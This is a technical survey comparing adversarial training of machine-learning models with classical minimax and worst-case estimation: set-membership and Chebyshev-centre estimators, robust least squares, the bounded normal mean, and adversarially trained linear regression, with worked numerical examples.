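# Does Adversarial Training Approximate Worst-Case Robust Estimation under Bounded Perturbations?

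## What adversarial training minimises and what worst-case estimation asks

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models less sensitive to small, deliberately harmful changes in their inputs. For example, someone with access to an image classifier can often make it label a dog as a cat by changing the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to see. Adversarial training fits the model to images altered in this way instead of to the originals. Minimax estimation, an older idea from statistics, is a method for choosing a rule to estimate an unknown quantity from data. The chosen rule is the one with the smallest maximum expected error. Both methods minimise a maximum, but whether adversarial training is a practical way to compute a minimax estimator depends largely on what each maximum is taken over.

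### Loss, risk and the size of a perturbation

Suppose the data consist of $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is a list of input numbers, such as pixel values, and $y_i$ is the label or quantity to predict. An estimator is a rule that turns such a sample into an estimate of something unknown, which here is a function $f$ that predicts $y$ from $x$. A loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ scores a single prediction. It is commonly the absolute or squared error when $y$ is a number. When $y$ is a class, it is usually cross-entropy, a smooth penalty that grows as the model gives the correct class less probability.

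The risk of $f$ is its expected loss on new data from the same source. Computing it requires the data distribution, which the learner does not have, so ordinary training minimises the average loss over the sample instead.

A norm measures the size of a vector. The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, and the maximum norm is the largest absolute entry. All vectors of norm at most $\varepsilon$ form a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, which is a cube for the maximum norm. The choice of norm matters because the same perturbation can be small in one norm and much larger in another. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 entries, so changing each of them by $\varepsilon$ gives a perturbation with maximum norm $\varepsilon$ but Euclidean norm of about $55\varepsilon$.

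### The objective and the training loop

Write $\theta$ for the parameters of a model $f_\theta$. Adversarial training looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le \varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

For each training input, the inner maximisation holds the model and the label fixed and finds the perturbation $\delta_i$ within the radius that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation then finds the parameters that make the average of these worst losses smallest.

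Replacing the average over the sample by an expectation over the data distribution gives the adversarial risk,

$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

*Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Tu, Zhang and Tao, 2018) distinguishes adversarial empirical risk from adversarial expected risk. The robust optimum is the function with the lowest adversarial expected risk, so it depends on the distribution and the perturbation radius but not on any sample.

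The objective took its now standard form in deep learning when Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed it as a common description of earlier attacks and defences. They traced formulations of this type back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who is also a founder of minimax theory, so the family resemblance is no accident. Earlier defences had mostly approximated the inner maximum with one step along the sign of the gradient. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps. Their loop, for the maximum norm, runs as follows:

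1. Draw a small batch of training pairs.
2. For each input $x$ in the batch, choose a random starting point $x^0$ inside the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and move every entry by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. Then return to the ball by clipping any entry that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value:
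$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x^t),y)\big).$$
4. Repeat the previous step a set number of times and keep the last point.
5. Treat the altered inputs as ordinary training data with their original labels, and take one gradient step in $\theta$ to lower the loss on them.
6. Start again with a new batch. The old perturbations are useless by now, since the model has changed.

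(The attack is called descent because it descends the negative of the loss, which means it climbs the loss itself.) On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, with 40 steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they used a radius of 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, with 7 steps of 2. In both cases the attack can move from the centre of the cube to its surface, but not from one face to the opposite one, so the random start has some influence on where the attack ends.

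*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes adversarial training as still the dominant defence. According to the paper, the leading entries on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, extend adversarial training with synthetic images or with TRADES, a penalty on differences between a model's predictions on clean and perturbed inputs.

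### The statistician's problem

A minimax problem starts from a declaration of ignorance. The statistician names a class $\mathcal{P}$ of data distributions, any of which might be the truth, and scores an estimator $\hat f$ under each of them by its risk $R(\hat f, P)$, which now averages over the random sample as well. The quantity of interest is

$$\inf_{\hat f}\ \sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ R(\hat f,P).$$

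The infimum and supremum generalise the minimum and maximum to cases where the extreme value can be approached but not reached. A rule that attains the infimum is a minimax estimator. Exact minimax estimators are hard to find outside a few classical problems, such as estimating the success rate of a biased coin or the mean of a normal distribution. Theorists therefore often look for the minimax rate instead, which is the speed at which the best achievable worst-case error shrinks as $n$ grows.

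Nothing in this definition mentions perturbed inputs. They can enter through the risk, though, and Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, put them there. With $f$ for the true regression function, the average of $y$ at each $x$, the simplest version of their problem is

$$\inf_{\hat f}\ \sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{\|x'-X\|\le\varepsilon}\big|\hat f(x')-f(X)\big|^2\Big].$$

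There are two suprema here, one inside the expectation and one outside it. Adversarial training has only the inside one.

The similarity between the terms "min-max" and "minimax" obscures this difference. In a footnote to *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020) use "min-max" for the optimisation problem of adversarial learning and "minimax" for the statistical lower bound on estimation error. Solving a min-max problem produces a set of parameters for the sample at hand, whereas a minimax lower bound establishes that no estimation rule can keep its error below a certain level for every truth in the class. That is why *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) describes minimax risk as a benchmark both for how hard a problem is and for whether a procedure is optimal.

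Adversarial training is an estimator in this sense because it takes a sample and returns a function, so it is one of the estimators over which the infimum is taken. Proving it minimax optimal would require bounding its error from above over the whole class of possible truths and showing that this bound matches the lower bound.

### Three maxima in one regression

Take the simplest regression there is, a line through the origin. The model predicts $\theta x$ for a single number $x$, and the loss is the absolute error. Let one data point be $x=3$, $y=5$, and let the slope be $\theta=2$. The prediction is 6 and the error 1. An attacker who may shift $x$ by at most 0.1 does most damage by moving it to 3.1, where the prediction is 6.2 and the error 1.2. In general the worst error is

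$$\max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon}|\theta(x+\delta)-y| = |\theta x-y|+\varepsilon|\theta|.$$

García Trillos and Jacobs (2023), in *An Analytical and Geometric Perspective on Adversarial Robustness*, derive the same identity for vector inputs. The dual norm of $\theta$, which is the most that a perturbation of size one can move the prediction, replaces $|\theta|$. Adversarial training on this problem is therefore an ordinary fit with a penalty on large slopes. The maximum is over perturbations of one input, with the slope and the data point fixed.

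The attacker could instead be allowed to rearrange the whole data distribution. García Trillos and Jacobs show that if no probability mass may move farther than $\varepsilon$, the worst distribution gives exactly the adversarial risk. Limiting only the average distance moved gives the attacker more options. Switching to squared error, suppose a line of slope 2 misses each of two data points by 1. Moving both points by 0.1 in the harmful direction raises the mean squared error from 1 to 1.44. Moving one point by 0.2 and leaving the other in place keeps the average distance at 0.1 but raises the error to 1.48. This average distance is the (first) Wasserstein distance, and Tu and colleagues use the risk under the worst distribution within a Wasserstein ball as an upper bound on the adversarial risk. They call this approach minimax too, which gives the word a third meaning.

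Both cases took the source of the clean data as given. Suppose instead that the true slope $\theta_0$ is unknown and lies between $-3$ and 3, and that a rule ignores the data and always estimates the slope as 2. If $\theta_0=2$, the rule makes no error on clean inputs, and an attacker with radius 0.1 can add an error of at most 0.2. If $\theta_0=-3$, the rule's error at $x$ is $5|x|$ even without an attack. The statistician's supremum is taken over $\theta_0$, so the second case determines its value. The maximum over perturbations doesn't reveal this weakness, because the attacker can change the inputs but not $\theta_0$.

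### Perturbed future inputs and corrupted training data

Adversarial training is meant to protect a model against attacks on the inputs it receives after training, not against bad training data. The training sample is assumed to be clean, and the method alters its inputs to simulate those later attacks. Peng and Yang also assume that the estimator is fitted to unperturbed data and that the attack comes at prediction time.

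An attack on the sample itself, often called poisoning, is a different problem with a different literature. Its basic model is Huber contamination, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, writes as

$$P_{\text{obs}} = (1-\eta)P+\eta Q.$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of interest, $\eta$ is a small fraction, and $Q$ can be any distribution. A few data points may therefore be arbitrarily wrong while the rest are untouched, whereas the attacker in adversarial training may change every input, but only slightly. Methods that protect against one kind of corruption do little against the other. For example, ten measurements of 1 have mean 1. Replacing one of them with 1,001 raises the mean to 101 but leaves the median at 1, because the median does not depend on how far away an outlier lies. Adversarial training lacks this protection because every example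 keeps its weight of $1/n$, however extreme it is. Conversely, a fit that resists outliers may still have a steep slope, in which case a small shift in a future input changes its prediction substantially.

### Four places where the two can part

Even with future inputs as the only target, an adversarially trained network can differ from a minimax estimator because the objective is different, the sample is finite, and both the inner maximisation and the outer minimisation are imperfect.

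Adversarial training lacks the supremum over truths, and its objective also differs from that of worst-case estimation in several smaller ways. It measures error against the observed label $y$, as if the attacker knew the label in advance, while Peng and Yang measure it against the true function $f$. They show that this matters little for absolute error, because the label-based risk exceeds theirs by at most the average size of the noise. They also show that the TRADES objective, with squared error, equal weights and the noise variance subtracted, agrees with their adversarial risk up to constant factors. The mismatch is more serious in classification, where practitioners minimise a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy instead of the number of mistakes. Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, give an example where the perturbed surrogate loss gets arbitrarily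 close to its optimum while the attacker succeeds every time, even though a classifier with an error rate of one half exists. Their remedy is to choose the classifier's decision threshold separately. Finally, adversarial training searches only the functions that the chosen network can represent. *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (2023) counts this restriction as approximation error, one part of the distance between a trained network's adversarial risk and the lowest possible.

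Training on a finite sample introduces further error. *GRAPE* (2026) describes robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues reported in 2020. As adversarial training continues, a network can keep improving on perturbed training examples while its accuracy on perturbed test examples stalls or falls. In ordinary linear regression without noise, enough data points determine the coefficients exactly, but Xing and colleagues prove that the error in estimating the robust optimum still has a lower bound above zero. The robust optimum depends on how the inputs vary together, which can only be estimated from a sample.

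PGD approximates the inner maximisation by returning a perturbation within the radius, but the loss there may be less than the true maximum. Training therefore minimises a lower bound on the stated objective, and a low value does not rule out higher losses at perturbations that the attack missed. Experiments are needed to measure the size of this gap in practice.

The outer minimisation is hard because the loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so gradient steps can end far from the best parameters. There is also some doubt about the gradient itself, because step 5 of the loop differentiates the loss at the perturbed input as if the perturbation did not depend on $\theta$. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is continuously differentiable and the perturbation maximises it exactly. Mądry and colleagues point out that neither condition holds for their networks,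 and rely on observing that the training loss on perturbed inputs still goes down.

Li and Telgarsky prove that adversarial training of a network with one hidden layer can bring its adversarial risk arbitrarily close to the lowest value any function could achieve, for general data distributions. The result requires an oracle that supplies the exact worst perturbation at every step. It also requires early stopping, which keeps the parameters close enough to their starting values that both the optimisation and the sampling error stay tractable. Under these conditions the network approaches the robust optimum for one distribution. This does not settle the minimax question, which involves a supremum over possible truths. In September 2025, Peng and Yang still listed it as open whether adversarial training attains the minimax rate.

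## Classical estimators for errors of bounded size

Engineers, approximation theorists and statisticians derived optimal estimators for worst-case error long before adversarial training existed. Many of their problems are small enough to solve on paper or with a standard convex solver, so they give concrete examples of these estimators. In these problems, $x$ usually stands for the unknown quantity and $y$ for the data.

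### The smallest ball around the feasible set

Set-membership estimation uses no probabilities. The data are $y = Ax + e$, where $A$ is a known matrix and the error $e$ can be anything with norm at most $\varepsilon$. Prior knowledge may also restrict $x$, for example to pixel values between 0 and 255. Every $x$ that satisfies both constraints is a feasible truth, and nothing in the data favours one of them over another. Eldar, Beck and Teboulle (2008), in *A Minimax Chebyshev Estimator for Bounded Error Estimation*, therefore choose the estimate whose distance to the farthest feasible truth is smallest:

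$$\min_{\hat x}\ \max_{x\in Q}\ \|x-\hat x\|,$$

where $Q$ is the feasible set. The solution is the Chebyshev centre of $Q$, meaning the centre of the smallest ball that contains it. The radius of that ball is the guaranteed error.

Suppose three thermometers, each accurate to within 1 degree, read 3, 3 and 4.4. Either of the first two readings puts the temperature between 2 and 4, and the last puts it between 3.4 and 5.4, so it must lie between 3.4 and 4. The Chebyshev centre is 3.7, which is off by at most 0.3. The average of the readings, which is the least-squares estimate, is about 3.47 and can be off by 0.53. The repeated reading pulls the average down, although it rules out no temperature that the same reading had not ruled out already. (With independent random errors the repetition would be evidence. A bare bound allows both thermometers to be wrong by the same amount.)

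Least squares minimises the data error, the mismatch between $y$ and $A\hat x$. Eldar and colleagues point out that a small data error does not imply a small estimation error, the distance from $\hat x$ to $x$. The two can differ greatly when $A$ nearly erases some features of $x$, as blurring does to the fine detail of an image. In their simulation of a heat equation, the squared error of an approximate Chebyshev centre was 196 times smaller than that of constrained least squares under one setting of the prior bounds, and 55 times smaller under another. On a small deblurring problem, the reduction was 33%. Both simulations used Gaussian noise and measured the error for a particular true signal, so they illustrate the method's accuracy without measuring its worst-case error.

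Eldar and colleagues approximate the centre because finding it exactly is usually intractable. For a fixed $\hat x$, finding the farthest feasible $x$ means maximising a convex function, which can have many local maxima. They use semidefinite relaxation, which enlarges the feasible set until the problem becomes tractable, so the error they compute is never smaller than the true worst case. Adversarial training has a similar difficulty with its inner maximisation, but it usually relies on PGD, which finds a loss that is never larger than the true worst case.

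For a closed, bounded and convex $Q$, the Chebyshev centre is unique and lies in $Q$. Without convexity, it can fall outside $Q$. If $x$ can only be $-1$ or $1$, the centre is 0, which has the smallest worst-case error even though $x$ cannot be 0. *A unified framework for solving a general class of conditional and robust set-membership estimation problems* (2014) gives an example of this kind and computes a "conditional" centre that must lie in the set. In the two-point case, this restriction raises the worst-case error from 1 to 2.

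### Optimal recovery of functions

Optimal recovery applies the same reasoning to unknown functions. The name goes back to a survey by Micchelli and Rivlin in the late 1970s. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, explain it with functions on a circle of circumference 1 whose values at any two points differ by at most the distance between those points. Suppose we know the exact values $y_i$ of such a function $f$ at $n$ points $x_i$. At distance $d$ from $x_i$, $f$ must lie between $y_i-d$ and $y_i+d$. Together these limits leave a band of possible values, and the function halfway up the band is the Chebyshev centre. Its error at any point is at most the distance to the nearest $x_i$, so with equally spaced points the error is at most $1/(2n)$.

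No other method can guarantee a smaller error. Let $f_0(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest sample point. Both $f_0$ and $-f_0$ are zero at every sample point, so any method receives the same data for both and must return the same answer. For at least one of the two functions, that answer's largest error is at least the maximum of $f_0$, which is $1/(2n)$ for equally spaced points and no smaller for any other arrangement.

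The centre of a more complicated class may be too hard to find, but Krieg and Ullrich note that any member of the class that agrees with the data comes within a factor of two of the best guarantee. This function and the truth both lie in the smallest enclosing ball, whose radius $r$ is the best guarantee, and two points in that ball are at most $2r$ apart. A neural network that fits its training data exactly gets this guarantee only if it also belongs to the class, which here would mean that it never changes too steeply between the data points.

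When the data contain bounded errors, the optimal rule is often a penalised fit. Foucart and Liao (2021), in *Optimal Recovery from Inaccurate Data in Hilbert Spaces*, study an unknown that lies within a fixed distance of a given subspace, with linear measurements whose total error has norm at most $\eta$. Earlier work had established that the best estimate minimises a weighted sum of the squared distance from the subspace and the squared mismatch with the data. Foucart and Liao show how to compute the weights.

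A small case shows where the penalty comes from. Let the unknown be a point $(a,b)$ no farther than 5 from the origin, and suppose a measurement of $a$, accurate to within 1, gives 4. Nobody measures $b$. Then $a$ lies between 3 and 5. If $a=5$, then $b$ must be 0, but if $a=3$, then $b$ can be anything from $-4$ to $4$. The smallest circle around all the feasible points has centre $(3,0)$ and radius 4, so the best estimate of $a$ is 3, not 4. Foucart and Liao's formula for this case puts weight $1-\eta/|y| = 3/4$ on the data, and minimising

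$$\tfrac14(a^2+b^2)+\tfrac34(a-4)^2$$

gives the same point. Shrinking the estimate towards zero is optimal here even though the problem contains no noise distribution. *S-Procedure Relaxation* (2023) lists it as an open question whether penalised fits always produce the Chebyshev centre in a broader family of such problems.

The Chebyshev centre is the best estimate for any given data. Minimaxity is a weaker requirement, since it only limits the error under the least helpful data. The centre depends nonlinearly on the data, but Foucart and Liao use the weaker requirement to find a linear rule with the same overall guarantee. A user can compute this rule once and apply it to any new data.

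### Robust least squares

Set-membership estimation in its basic form treats $A$ as exact. In a regression, however, the rows of $A$ are the inputs, $x$ holds the coefficients and a vector $b$ holds the targets, so an attack on the inputs is an error in $A$. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, allow bounded errors in both $A$ and $b$ and minimise the worst residual:

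$$\min_x\ \max_{\|[\Delta A\ \ \Delta b]\|_F\le\rho}\ \big\|(A+\Delta A)x-(b+\Delta b)\big\|.$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and the other norms are Euclidean.

The inner maximum has a formula. Write $r=Ax-b$ for the residual, $M=[\Delta A\ \ \Delta b]$ for the joint perturbation, and $z$ for the vector $x$ with an extra entry $-1$ at the end. The perturbed residual is then $r+Mz$. By the triangle inequality and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to each row of $M$,

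$$\|r+Mz\|\ \le\ \|r\|+\|M\|_F\,\|z\|\ \le\ \|Ax-b\|+\rho\sqrt{\|x\|^2+1}.$$

The matrix $M=\rho\,u z^{\top}/\|z\|$ attains this bound, where $u$ is the unit vector in the direction of $r$ (any unit vector if $r=0$). It has Frobenius norm $\rho$, and $Mz=\rho\|z\|u$ points in the same direction as $r$, so the lengths of $r$ and $Mz$ add. The worst residual is therefore exactly $\|Ax-b\|+\rho\sqrt{\|x\|^2+1}$.

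Minimising this expression is a second-order cone programme, a type of convex problem that Lobo et al. (1998) define as minimising a linear function while keeping the norms of certain linear expressions below other linear expressions. El Ghaoui and Lebret's algorithm costs about as much as one singular value decomposition of $A$, a routine matrix computation. They also interpret the method as Tikhonov regularisation, which is least squares with a penalty on $\|x\|^2$. Setting the gradient to zero shows why. When the residual is not zero, the solution satisfies

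$$(A^\top A+\mu I)\,x=A^\top b,\qquad \mu=\frac{\rho\,\|Ax-b\|}{\sqrt{\|x\|^2+1}},$$

so the perturbation bound determines the strength of the penalty. Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues (1997), in *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties*, solved a closely related problem in the same year.

Robust least squares resembles adversarial training more than set-membership estimation does, because robust least squares and adversarial training both measure the mismatch with the targets rather than the distance to the true coefficients. Robust least squares sets one perturbation budget $\rho$ for the whole data set, whereas adversarial training gives each sample its own budget $\delta$ and does not perturb the targets. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta$, *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023)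 writes the adversarial training objective as the average of $(|y_i-x_i^\top\beta|+\delta\|\beta\|_*)^2$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm.

Suppose two samples have residuals 1 and 7, the coefficient vector has length 1, and the attack changes only the inputs. If each input may move by 1, the residuals grow to 2 and 8, and their squares sum to 68. A shared budget of the same total size has $\rho=\sqrt2$. The worst attack divides it in proportion to the residuals, which grow to 1.2 and 8.4, and their squares sum to 72. A shared budget always allows at least as much damage as equal separate budgets of the same total size, because it allows an equal split. Its worst attack also leaves a sample that the model fits exactly unchanged, as long as other samples have nonzero residuals, whereas adversarial training perturbs that sample as much as any other.

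Spreading a fixed total perturbation $\rho$ evenly over $n$ samples perturbs each one by only $\rho/\sqrt n$, so $\rho$ has to grow like $\sqrt n$ to match an attack of constant size on every input.

### A normal mean within known bounds

Statisticians usually treat the noise as random and place the bound on the unknown instead. In the bounded normal mean problem, the observation $y$ equals an unknown $\theta$ plus normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\theta$ lies between $-m$ and $m$. The aim is to find the minimax estimator under squared error.

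The standard way to find the minimax estimator is through average risk. Given a prior on $\theta$, that is, a probability distribution over its possible values, the Bayes rule is the estimator with the smallest average risk. For squared error, it is the mean of $\theta$ given $y$. An average cannot exceed a maximum, so the average risk of the Bayes rule is a lower bound on the minimax risk. The least favourable prior makes this bound as large as possible. *Adapting to Misspecification* (2023) explains that when a minimax theorem applies, this largest bound equals the minimax risk, and the Bayes rule for the least favourable prior is the minimax estimator.

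Casella and Strawderman (1981), in *Estimating a Bounded Normal Mean*, found this prior for intervals up to about two standard deviations wide. It puts probability one half on each endpoint. Given $y$, the odds of $m$ against $-m$ are $e^{2my}$, so the mean of $\theta$ is

$$\hat\theta(y)=m\tanh(my).$$

With $m=1$, the hyperbolic tangent rule gives an estimate of 0.46 for an observation of 0.5, and 0.96 for an observation of 2. Clipping $y$ to the interval gives 0.5 and 1. *Comparisons of the Performances of Estimators of a Bounded Normal Mean* (Dou and van Eeden, 2009) reports that the hyperbolic tangent rule has lower risk than clipping throughout the interval when $m\le1$, and that it is minimax up to $m\approx1.057$. For $m$ up to this value, its risk is largest at the endpoints, where the prior has all its mass, so its maximum risk equals its average risk under the prior and no rule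 can have a lower maximum risk. For larger $m$, the risk at 0 is higher than at the endpoints, and a prior on the endpoints alone is no longer the least favourable. For $m$ between 1.4 and 1.6, a prior on $-m$, 0 and $m$ is least favourable.

Knowing the bound reduces risk much more when the bound is tight. Using $y$ as the estimate has risk 1 everywhere. In Dou and van Eeden's comparison, rules that use the bound lower the worst-case risk by about 80% at $m=0.5$ and 55% at $m=1$, but by only about 4% at $m=3$.

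For every $m$, the least favourable prior is supported on finitely many points. Barletta and Dytso (2026), in *Fisher Information and Support Complexity of Gaussian Mixtures*, prove that the number of points grows at least as fast as $m\sqrt{\log m}$ and that each point has probability at most of order $1/m$. As $m$ grows, the prior, after rescaling, approaches a smooth density proportional to $\cos^2(\pi\theta/2m)$.

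According to this theory, minimising an average also minimises the maximum when the average is taken over the least favourable prior. Adversarial training minimises an average over the training data, and people rarely collect data to match that prior.

### An interval or two points

The best guaranteed error can depend strongly on which values of the unknown are possible, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose we observe $y=x+e$, with $|e|\le\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon<1$, and want to recover $x$. If $x$ can be anything in $[-1,1]$, the best guaranteed error is $\varepsilon$. Returning $y$ is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, and no estimator can guarantee less, because $y=0$ could come from $x=\varepsilon$ or $x=-\varepsilon$, and every estimate is at least $\varepsilon$ away from one of them. If $x$ can only be $-1$ or $1$, the error is too small to change its sign, so the sign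 of $y$ recovers $x$ exactly.

Suppose adversarial training fits a function $f$ that predicts $x$ from $y$. The clean inputs are the true values, the attacker may shift each by up to $\varepsilon=0.5$, and the sample contains only $-1$ and $1$. The sign function has zero loss on this sample under every allowed attack. Training does not require the assumption that $x$ takes only two values, because the training loss averages only over values in the sample. The set-membership estimator for the interval does worse on the same data. When $y=0.5$, its feasible set is $[0,1]$ and its estimate is 0.5, even if every $x$ so far has been $-1$ or $1$.

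The advantage reverses if $x=0$ occurs later. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, any function with zero adversarial loss on the sample must return 1 at $y=0.5$, so its error is 1 if $x=0$, twice the best guarantee for the interval. The sign function's error can be almost 1.5, when $x$ is just below 0.5 and $y$ is just below 0.

A set-membership estimator restricted in advance to $\{-1,1\}$ would recover $x$ just as well, so the gap comes from the assumptions about $x$. Krieg and Ullrich describe the worst-case error over a class as the best bound that the prior knowledge can guarantee, and concede that in many applications it is hard to say which class is right. For example, nobody can write down the set of all natural photographs. That is a good reason to learn from a sample, but doing so gives up the guarantee for every member of a declared set.

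Even a truth that does appear in the sample may get little protection if it is rare. Let $x$ be $-1$, 0 or 1, let $\varepsilon=0.6$, and let a fraction $p$ of the training values be 0, with the rest divided equally between $-1$ and $1$. An observation between 0.4 and 0.6 could come from 0 or from 1. If $f$ returns $c$ there, returns $-c$ on the mirror image, and is exact everywhere else, the average worst squared error is

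$$(1-p)(1-c)^2+p\,c^2,$$

which is smallest at $c=1-p$. With $p=0.01$, adversarial training returns 0.99 for these ambiguous observations, so a true 0 can suffer an error of 0.99. The set-membership estimator returns the centre of $\{0,1\}$, which is 0.5, and is never off by more than 0.5. Adversarial training arrives at the same rule when $p=1/2$, the least favourable frequency of zeros.

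## Linear regression, where the worst perturbation has a formula

In linear regression, a formula gives the worst perturbation, so there is no need to search for it. The remaining minimisation is convex, so a standard solver finds the best coefficients. Any gap between adversarial training and worst-case estimation must therefore come from the objective or the finite sample, and we can calculate much of that gap when the inputs are Gaussian.

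### The inner maximum

By adding a vector $u$ of norm at most $\delta$ to the input, the attacker can shift the prediction $x^\top\beta$ by anything from $-\delta\|\beta\|_*$ to $\delta\|\beta\|_*$. The most harmful shift has the same sign as the residual $r=x^\top\beta-y$, which gives the squared error already met in the comparison with robust least squares:

$$\max_{\|u\|\le\delta}\big((x+u)^\top\beta-y\big)^2=\big(|x^\top\beta-y|+\delta\|\beta\|_*\big)^2.$$

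The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the worst Euclidean perturbation is a step of length $\delta$ in the direction of $\beta$ or $-\beta$. The dual of the maximum norm is $\|\beta\|_1$, the sum of the absolute coefficients, and the attacker moves every entry by $\delta$, up or down depending on the sign of its coefficient. With $\beta=(3,-4)$ and $\delta=0.1$, the Euclidean attacker adds 0.5 to the error and the maximum-norm attacker adds 0.7. In both cases, the attack depends on the data point only through the sign of its residual.

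Ribeiro and colleagues extend the formula to every convex loss, because a convex function on an interval is largest at an endpoint. In logistic regression with labels $-1$ and $1$, for example, the worst-case loss is $\log(1+\exp(-y\,x^\top\beta+\delta\|\beta\|_*))$.

Averaging the squared version over the sample and multiplying out gives

$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2\;+\;2\delta\|\beta\|_*\cdot\frac1n\sum_i|r_i|\;+\;\delta^2\|\beta\|_*^2 .$$

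The first term is ordinary least squares, and the last is a familiar penalty on large coefficients. The middle term is unusual because it penalises the norm with a weight that depends on how badly the model fits. This term accounts for most of the difference between adversarial training and older penalised methods.

### From exact fit to zero

When there are more coefficients than data points, many coefficient vectors usually fit the data exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training picks the one with the smallest dual norm, called the minimum-norm interpolator, if and only if the radius is at most

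$$\bar\delta=\frac{1}{n\|\hat\alpha\|_\infty}.$$

Here the rows of $X$ are the inputs, and $\hat\alpha$ maximises $\alpha^\top y$ subject to $\|X^\top\alpha\|\le1$. Each entry $\hat\alpha_i$ is the rate at which the smallest norm needed for an exact fit changes with $y_i$.

The threshold follows from comparing how two terms change when the model leaves a small residual of size $s$ at sample $i$ instead of fitting it exactly. The middle term rises by about $2\delta\|\beta\|_*\,s/n$. The norm can then fall, which lowers the last term by at most about $2\delta^2\|\beta\|_*|\hat\alpha_i|\,s$. The increase is proportional to $\delta$ and the decrease to $\delta^2$, so the exact fit is better when the radius is small enough. Ridge regression has no such middle term. A small residual adds only $s^2/n$ to its objective, so the exact fit stops being optimal as soon as the penalty is positive.

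At the other extreme, $\beta=0$ is a solution if and only if $\delta\ge\|X^\top y\|/\|y\|_1$.

Take a single data point $x=(1,1)$ with $y=1$, and let the perturbations be Euclidean. Only the part of $\beta$ that points along $x$ helps the fit, so let $\beta=(t/2,t/2)$. The prediction is $t$, the length of $\beta$ is $t/\sqrt2$, and for $t$ between 0 and 1 the worst absolute error is

$$(1-t)+\frac{\delta t}{\sqrt2}.$$

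This is a straight line in $t$. It slopes downwards when $\delta<\sqrt2$, so $t=1$, an exact fit, is best, and upwards when $\delta>\sqrt2$, so $t=0$ is best. The two general formulas also give $\sqrt2$. The constraint on $\alpha$ gives $\hat\alpha=1/\sqrt2$, so $\bar\delta=\sqrt2$, and $\|X^\top y\|/\|y\|_1=\sqrt2$. The distance from $(1,1)$ to the origin is $\sqrt2$ as well. An attacker with a larger radius can move the input to the origin, where every linear model predicts 0, so no model can beat $\beta=0$. Ridge regression with penalty weight $\lambda$ gives $t=2/(2+\lambda)$, which varies smoothly between the two extremes without reaching either.

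With more data the two thresholds usually differ, but the sudden change to an exact fit remains. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) had already proved that some positive threshold exists. The later paper computes it and confirms it in simulations with 60 data points and 200 features, where the training error dropped abruptly to zero at $\bar\delta$. With ridge regression and the lasso (least squares with a penalty on $\|\beta\|_1$, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero), the error approached zero only gradually as the penalty vanished.

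The jump is awkward for a defender because adversarial training produces the same model for every radius from just above zero up to $\bar\delta$. That model fits the training labels exactly, including their noise.

Between the thresholds, adversarial training resembles the older methods closely. Suppose that the inputs have mean zero, the labels are positive, and the coefficients are small enough that every prediction stays below its label. The mean absolute residual is then just the mean label $\bar y$, whatever $\beta$ is, and the objective becomes

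$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2+2\delta\bar y\,\|\beta\|_*+\delta^2\|\beta\|_*^2 .$$

The penalty now depends on the norm alone. Training against maximum-norm attacks therefore gives the same solution as the lasso at some penalty strength, and training against Euclidean attacks gives the same solution as ridge regression at some penalty strength. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the methods on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each. As the radius or penalty varied, the coefficients from maximum-norm training were almost indistinguishable from those of the lasso. Euclidean training gave coefficients close to those of ridge regression until the radius reached about 0.3, where all of its coefficients dropped to zero together.

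### Radii that shrink with the sample

Since adversarial training acts as a penalty, we can ask how well it estimates the true coefficients $\beta_0$ when nobody attacks the model. Here $y=x^\top\beta_0$ plus noise.

The usual guarantees for the lasso require a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, which the user rarely knows. For maximum-norm adversarial training, Ribeiro and colleagues prove an error bound that holds whenever

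$$\delta>\frac{3\,\|X^\top e\|_\infty}{\|e\|_1},$$

where $e$ is the vector of noise values. Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the required radius stays the same. The middle term of the objective explains why: noisier labels leave larger residuals, and larger residuals strengthen the penalty automatically. The square-root lasso, which penalises the root of the mean squared error instead of the mean squared error, has the same property. It is also a relative of robust least squares, with a separate Euclidean perturbation budget for each column of $X$ instead of each sample.

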